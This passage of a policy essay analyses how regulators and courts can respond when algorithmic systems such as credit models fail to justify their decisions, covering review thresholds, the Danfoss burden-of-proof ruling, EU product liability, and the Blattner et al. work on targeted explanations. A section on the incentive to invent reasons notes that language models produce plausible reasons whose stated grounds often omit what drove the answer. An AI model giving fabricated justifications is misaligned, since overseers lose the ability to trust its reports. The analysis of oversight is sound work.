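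### How the cost of a mistake sets the response

An overseer who reverses a compliant decision makes one kind of error, and one who leaves a non-compliant decision in place makes another. Let p be the probability that the decision is non-compliant. If her only choices are to reverse it or leave it, she should reverse it when

p > cost of a wrongful reversal / (cost of a wrongful reversal + cost of leaving a bad decision in place)

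Suppose the applicant wants €10,000 and the lender's original margin is €25 per €100 lent. If her 28% default risk is correct, lending to her would lose an average of €10 per €100 (0.72 × 25 − 0.28 × 100), so wrongly reversing the refusal would cost €1,000. Suppose also that leaving a non-compliant refusal in place costs €3,000, mostly to her. Reversal then makes sense if the probability that the refusal is non-compliant is above 1,000/(1,000 + 3,000), or 25%. This threshold lies between the two results.

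The overseer can also order a review. Suppose a review costs €100, finds half of all non-compliant refusals, and never overturns a compliant one. The expected gain from each response, compared with leaving the refusal in place, would be:

| Response | 9.5% chance of non-compliance | 39% chance of non-compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Review the refusal | €43 | €481 |
| Reverse the refusal | −€619 | €548 |

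She should order a review on the weaker evidence and reverse the refusal on the stronger evidence. Without a failure to justify, she would do nothing, because a review at the original 5% would lose €25.

If an agency stops a disabled man's benefits and can't explain why, he may lose his home, while paying him for another month costs the agency little. Even with only a 9.5% chance that the decision was wrong, the agency should keep paying during the review if wrongly stopping the money does more than about ten times as much harm as wrongly continuing it. A fine needs stronger evidence than a reversal because it punishes the provider instead of only correcting the decision.

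### Treating opacity as a breach

The simplest rule for an overseer is to count every failed justification as a breach. The European Court of Justice came close to this in 1988, when it condemned a French recruitment system that was too opaque for national courts to supervise. The court treated the opacity as contrary to equal access to jobs.

This rule works when the law requires reasons. An American lender that gives no specific reasons for a refusal, and doesn't tell the applicant she can ask for them, has broken Regulation B, even if the applicant was a terrible credit risk. But breaching the duty to explain is different from breaching the declared purpose. An overseer who treated all 3,150 failures in the first calculation as non-compliant decisions would be wrong about 2,850 of them.

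### Making the provider prove its case

Under a more moderate rule, the failure shifts the burden of proof. The leading European precedent is the Danfoss ruling, the European Court of Justice's *Asunto 109/88* (1989). Danfoss, a Danish company, paid everyone in a grade the same basic wage, then added individual supplements for flexibility, training and seniority. Employees knew their total pay but not which criteria the company had applied to them, or how.

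A union brought a claim on behalf of two women and showed that men in their grades earned more on average. It lost in 1985 because the figures covered too few people. It then brought a new claim using pay data for 157 workers between 1982 and 1986, which showed that men earned 6.85% more on average. The arbitration board asked the court who had to prove what.

The court ruled that the employer must prove its pay practice isn't discriminatory if the pay system completely lacks transparency and a woman shows, across a relatively large number of employees, that women earn less on average than men. The court reasoned that averages were the only evidence the women could obtain, so they would have no effective way to enforce equal pay if averages weren't enough to shift the burden of proof. To meet that burden, the employer would have to show how it had applied its criteria, which would make the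 system transparent.

The probability calculation supports requiring both opacity and a pay gap. Opacity alone is weak evidence if innocent employers are often opaque too. The pay gap raises the probability of discrimination before anyone asks for an explanation, so the employer's failure to give one matters more.

The ruling also shows what an employer has to prove, because the court examined each criterion separately:

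- **Flexibility, meaning the quality of someone's work:** if this criterion consistently disadvantaged women, the employer must have misused it, because the court found it inconceivable that women's work was generally worse.
- **Flexibility, meaning willingness to work varying hours and places:** the employer could reward this if it mattered for the employee's specific tasks.
- **Training:** the employer could reward this on the same condition.
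- **Seniority:** the employer needed no special justification, because experience generally helps people do their jobs better.

An overseer could examine a credit model's inputs in much the same way. But the applicant couldn't use the Danfoss rule on her own, since she has one refusal and no statistics. A regulator or consumer group would have to collect the decisions on many applicants. A lender could also disclose a little about its system and argue that it no longer completely lacks transparency.

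A newer EU directive closes part of that loophole for pay. It makes employers disprove discrimination once workers establish facts that suggest it, according to the European Parliament's *Equal pay for equal work between men and women* (2023). Employers also bear this burden when they haven't met their transparency duties, as the law firms Kliemt (2023) and Pinsent Masons explain. Member states had until 7 June 2026 to put the directive into national law, but only four did so on time, according to Simpson and Dian-Hansell's *The Transposition Deadline Has Passed And Most Member States Missed It*.

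The EU has adopted a similar approach to defective products, which now include software. The European Parliament's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2024) covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Suppose a hospital's diagnostic software misses a patient's internal bleeding and she suffers lasting harm. She would normally have to prove that the software was defective and that the defect caused the harm. If technical complexity makes this excessively difficult, she need only show that a defect, or its role in causing the harm, is likely. The directive gives machine learning as an example of such complexity, and she doesn't have to explain how the system works to use the rule.

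A court can also order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. If the manufacturer doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective, as the National Law Review explains. The directive doesn't apply this presumption to a manufacturer that discloses what it knows but can't explain its product. The patient then still has to show that a defect is likely. In both cases, the manufacturer can contest the conclusion that the product was defective.

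A manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available while it controlled the product. What the manufacturer itself knew is irrelevant. So showing that nobody could interpret a black-box model's weights shouldn't be enough if ordinary tests of its behaviour would have revealed the fault.

The directive wouldn't help the loan applicant, because it compensates for death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not for financial loss or discrimination alone. National courts may also apply it differently. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) says that member states generally can't make their rules stricter or more lenient, but that there will probably be real differences in how they interpret them.

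### Excluding systems that can't give reasons

Shifting the burden of proof is little use if neither side can prove anything. Lawmakers can instead ban a type of system from a particular use. In June 2022, the EU's Court of Justice decided a case about air passenger screening, brought by the Belgian human rights group Ligue des droits humains (C-817/19). Under an EU directive, police compare passengers' booking data with databases and with "pre-determined" criteria to find possible terrorists and serious criminals.

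The court held that this wording rules out self-learning systems that can change their criteria, or the weights of those criteria, without human intervention or review. It also reasoned, independently of the wording, that if nobody can understand why a program picked out a passenger, she may be unable to challenge the result in court, particularly if she suspects discrimination.

The judgment doesn't ban every model that people can't read. A lender's network usually keeps the same weights until engineers retrain it, so it doesn't change its own criteria as it runs. The court's concern about effective challenges still applies to such a network, though.

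The law professor Frank Pasquale suggested a broader exclusion in 2016. If a bank can't give customers a narrative account of its loan decisions, including the data and algorithms it used, policymakers could deny it some of the licences and privileges that financial companies depend on. This would give banks a strong reason to choose models they can explain. But it would also exclude models that are accurate and fair but unreadable, and banks might respond by inventing better narratives.

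Exclusion makes most sense where mistakes are serious and nobody can test the system properly or check its outputs against independent evidence, so the other remedies don't work. Ordinary lending doesn't clearly meet these conditions, since a regulator can test a credit model and a loan officer can examine an applicant's finances.

### A regulator who sees only a simplified explanation

A regulator could ban complex credit models, or allow them and inspect a simplified explanation of each. *Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) works out when each policy is better. It assumes that the lender wants the most accurate credit score, while the regulator wants a slightly different one, such as one that stays accurate in a recession or favours one ethnic group less. The score may depend on hundreds of variables, but the regulator sees only how it varies with a few of them,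 as estimated by a linear regression. She tells the lender what the weights in that regression must be, and the lender may use any model that produces them.

Blattner and colleagues prove that the lender will comply on the part of its model that the overseer can see and follow its own preferences on the rest. The overseer's choice of which variables to ask about therefore matters a great deal.

*Explanations with a Purpose* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2023) illustrates this with two facts about each borrower, whether they have defaulted before and whether they have a line of credit secured on their home. A past default is a bad sign in any economy. The line of credit is a good sign in normal times but a bad one in a recession. The lender averages over normal times and recessions, whereas the regulator cares only about recessions.

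Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of borrowers have a past default and 30% have a line of credit, and that the two facts are independent. On average, the lender predicts an 85% chance of repayment and the regulator wants 80%. They agree that a past default lowers the score by 20 points. The lender wants a line of credit to add 4 points, and the regulator wants it to subtract 6. They also agree on an interaction of 8 points, which means that the line of credit matters differently for people who have defaulted. The last column gives the average squared distance from the regulator's ideal score:

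| Policy | Average score | Effect of a line of credit | Distance from the regulator's ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 85% | +4 | 46 |
| Simple model that uses only past defaults | 80% | Ignored | 10.9 |
| Complex model, explained by past defaults | 80% | +4 | 21 |
| Complex model, explained by lines of credit | 80% | −6 | 0 |

Past defaults account for most of the variation in the lender's score, so a tool designed to summarise the model would produce an explanation based on them. But the lender and the regulator already agree about past defaults, so the regulator would do better to require the simple model than to rely on that explanation. If she asks about lines of credit instead, she corrects the only weight in dispute and keeps everything else that makes the complex model accurate. Blattner and colleagues call an explanation that focuses on the disputed weight a targeted explanation.

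Let f_L be the lender's ideal score, f_R the regulator's, and x the few variables that the explanation or the simple model uses. Blattner and colleagues prove that the regulator should allow complex models when

min over β of E[(f_L − f_R − x·β)²] < min over β of E[(f_R − x·β)²]

The left side is the part of their disagreement that the explanation misses, and the right side is the part of the regulator's ideal score that a simple model misses. The two sides may use different variables. In the example, the left side is 21 if the explanation covers past defaults and 0 if it covers lines of credit, while the right side is 10.9. Demanding simple models is therefore better only when the disagreement is large or hard to summarise compared with what a simple model misses of the ideal score.

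The test covered about 300,000 Americans who opened a credit card in 2012. The complex models were boosted decision trees with 518 variables. The simple models were linear regressions with five variables, and the explanations also used five. The regulator wanted more equal scores between ethnic minorities and other borrowers, so the targeted explanation used the variables that best predicted who belonged to a minority. Everyone with at least an 85% predicted chance of repayment was approved.

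| Model | Approval gap in favour of non-minority borrowers (percentage points) | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| Complex, no rule | 4.5 | 0.0934 |
| Simple, chosen by the lender | 1.8 | 0.1103 |
| Simple, chosen by the regulator | 1.0 | 0.1142 |
| Complex, general explanation | 0.9 | 0.1025 |
| Complex, targeted explanation | About 0 | 0.1031 |

Both kinds of explanation led to smaller gaps and more accurate predictions than either simple model. This is good evidence against demanding very simple models, but weaker evidence against Rudin's position, because a five-variable regression is much cruder than the readable models she recommends. The results also rely on estimates of borrowers' ethnicity based on their names and addresses. Under the targeted rule, the approval gap almost disappeared, but the average predicted chance of repayment was still 4 points lower for minorities, down from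 10.

The regulator also has to know where her interests and the lender's diverge. If she asks about ethnicity and the lender is exploiting something else, a targeted explanation can miss it. Because the explanation describes the whole scoring model, the regulator can use it to make the lender's rule comply better, but the applicant can't use it to find out why she scored 0.28.

### Setting the decision aside

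Someone who has lost a job or a benefit needs a remedy for her own case. In Houston, the school district used scores from a private company, SAS, to decide which teachers to dismiss. The scores estimated how much each teacher had improved pupils' test results. SAS kept its method secret, and the teachers couldn't check whether it had calculated their scores correctly.

In May 2017, a federal court allowed the teachers to take one of their constitutional claims to trial. The judge thought the district might well have denied them due process, because they had no meaningful way to find errors in scores that could lead to their dismissal. He wrote that if a public body's secret algorithm is incompatible with due process, the remedy is to overturn the policy and leave the trade secret alone. The court didn't annul any dismissals. The district settled later that year and agreed not to dismiss teachers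 on the basis of scores they couldn't verify.

The teachers lost a different argument, that the scores were too unreliable to be a rational way of improving teaching, because the judge held that the constitution lets governments use blunt tools. The scores could therefore serve their declared purpose well enough to meet that standard, even though the teachers were still wronged by being unable to check them. An overseer can likewise set a decision aside without concluding that it was non-compliant.

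This remedy fits a refusal to explain particularly well, because the provider can avoid it by letting people verify the result. It works better for a dismissal, where annulment lets the teacher keep her job, than for a loan refusal, where the applicant still has no loan. For a loan, the court or regulator would also have to set a deadline for a new decision and say what evidence the lender may use. American due process also binds only public bodies, so it doesn't cover private lenders.

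### Sending the case to a person

A person often makes the new decision, and the passenger-screening case shows that this can work. EU law requires officers to review each match individually, and the court noted that at least five out of six people whom the system picked out in 2018 and 2019 were false matches. Officers could identify the false matches because they had information beyond the match itself.

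Reviewers do much worse when they have to judge an output mainly from the model's explanation. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023) tested 457 American doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Each read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Some also saw an AI model's predictions, with or without an image highlighting the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model. Some of the models were deliberately biased, for example towards diagnosing pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over.

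| What the clinicians saw | Diagnostic accuracy |
|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% |
| Standard model | 75.9% |
| Standard model with explanations | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% |
| Biased model with explanations | 63.9% |

The explanations recovered about 2 of the 11 points lost to the biased models, a difference that could easily have been chance. As a test of AI in medicine, the study is now mainly of historical interest, since current systems are far more accurate and explain themselves in words. But it is still a reason for caution about relying on a reviewer to notice when an explanation makes no sense.

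Explanations in words can have the same weakness. In an experiment by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, 2025), 308 people answered factual questions with help from a language model. People relied more on the model's answers when it explained them, whether the answers were right or wrong. They relied less on wrong answers when the model also gave sources, or when its explanation contradicted itself.

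The additions that helped in that experiment gave people something to check. This suggests that a loan officer reviewing a refusal should get the applicant's bank statements and explanation of the late payment, as well as the model's reasons. The officer should also write down her own view before seeing the score, so that it can't influence her first judgment. Even then, these steps may help only a little, since doctors who knew their patients corrected only a small part of the American health algorithm's bias.

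Whether a review is worth its cost also depends on how many errors the reviewer catches. If a loan officer catches only 20% of non-compliant refusals instead of half, reviewing a refusal that has a 9.5% probability of being non-compliant brings an expected benefit of €57, which is less than the €100 cost. An overseer should therefore measure how many errors reviewers catch by planting decisions she knows are wrong among their cases.

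### The incentive to invent reasons

The main objection to penalising failed justifications is that companies will respond by writing more persuasive justifications. A language model can produce a plausible reason for almost any refusal in seconds, and a model's stated reasons often omit what changed its answer.

To see the damage in the earlier example, suppose a new penalty leads the lender to supply plausible reasons for nearly everything, so that justifications fail for only 10% of non-compliant decisions and 5% of compliant ones. Total failures fall from 3,150 to 525, but the number of non-compliant decisions that pass rises from 200 to 450. A failure still means a 9.5% chance of non-compliance, since 50 of the 525 failures come from non-compliant decisions. But a successful justification now lowers the chance of non-compliance from 5% to only 4.7%, compared with 2.9% before the penalty.

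An overseer can make inventing reasons less attractive than admitting to having none. If a missing justification costs the lender M, a false one costs F, and the overseer detects a false one with probability q, inventing a reason pays whenever

q × F < M

If an overseer tests one justification in ten and always detects a false one when she tests it, the penalty for a false justification has to be more than ten times the penalty for a missing one to deter fabrication. More frequent tests would allow a smaller ratio.

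When a lender admits it can't explain a refusal, the overseer should usually require a person to decide the application again instead of fining the lender. But if lenders were never penalized for such admissions, they would have little reason to build systems that people can understand. The overseer should therefore count these admissions and restrict what a lender may use the model for if they become common.

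The Danfoss rule is fairly hard to satisfy with an invented justification because the employer has to account for evidence about results. Saying that the company values flexibility doesn't explain why men earn 6.85% more than women. Rules that require only a narrative, like Pasquale's, are much easier to satisfy with a false one.

### A duty to give legally valid justifications

Some legal scholars want justification to be part of how AI systems work, so that overseers don't have to extract it afterwards. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist at Johns Hopkins University, has argued that people need justifiable AI more than explainable AI. Like Górski, she thinks the most important question is whether someone can support a decision with reasons that are valid under the relevant rules.

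Hadfield also contributed to *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026), which proposes designing AI systems to comply with laws that would apply to a person doing the same thing, even if those laws don't yet apply to AI. A medical system, for instance, would follow the rules on informed consent and discrimination. The paper also suggests adapting methods of legal interpretation to guide systems in cases that no rule clearly covers. It favors law over rules that companies write for themselves because, in a democracy, the public can hold lawmakers to account.

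Legal alignment would give an overseer a standard that the provider didn't choose. If a lender had declared only that its system "supports responsible lending", the overseer could still ask whether refusing a loan complied with credit and discrimination law. But a system that complies with the law may still be unable to show that it does, so legal alignment alone wouldn't prevent failed justifications.

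Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that law is only a minimum standard for good behaviour, and that someone has to decide which country's law applies when the developer, the servers and the affected person are in different places. They also acknowledge that legal concepts such as intent may not suit machines, and that AI systems aren't currently legal persons that can owe duties.

Talia Gillis and Josh Simons, whom Strandburg quotes, think that institutions should justify their choices about a model's design and use to regulators with real powers rather than to individuals. Müller likewise expects the people who rely on a system, rather than the system itself, to account for its decisions. They are right that the legal duty should fall on an organisation, because a regulator can fine a lender or restrict its licence but can't do either to a network. But a regulator who hears only about the design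 may never learn that the lender confused an applicant with someone else, so the lender should have to justify individual decisions too.

Even a legally valid justification can cite grounds that did not affect the score, so the overseer would still have to test the model.
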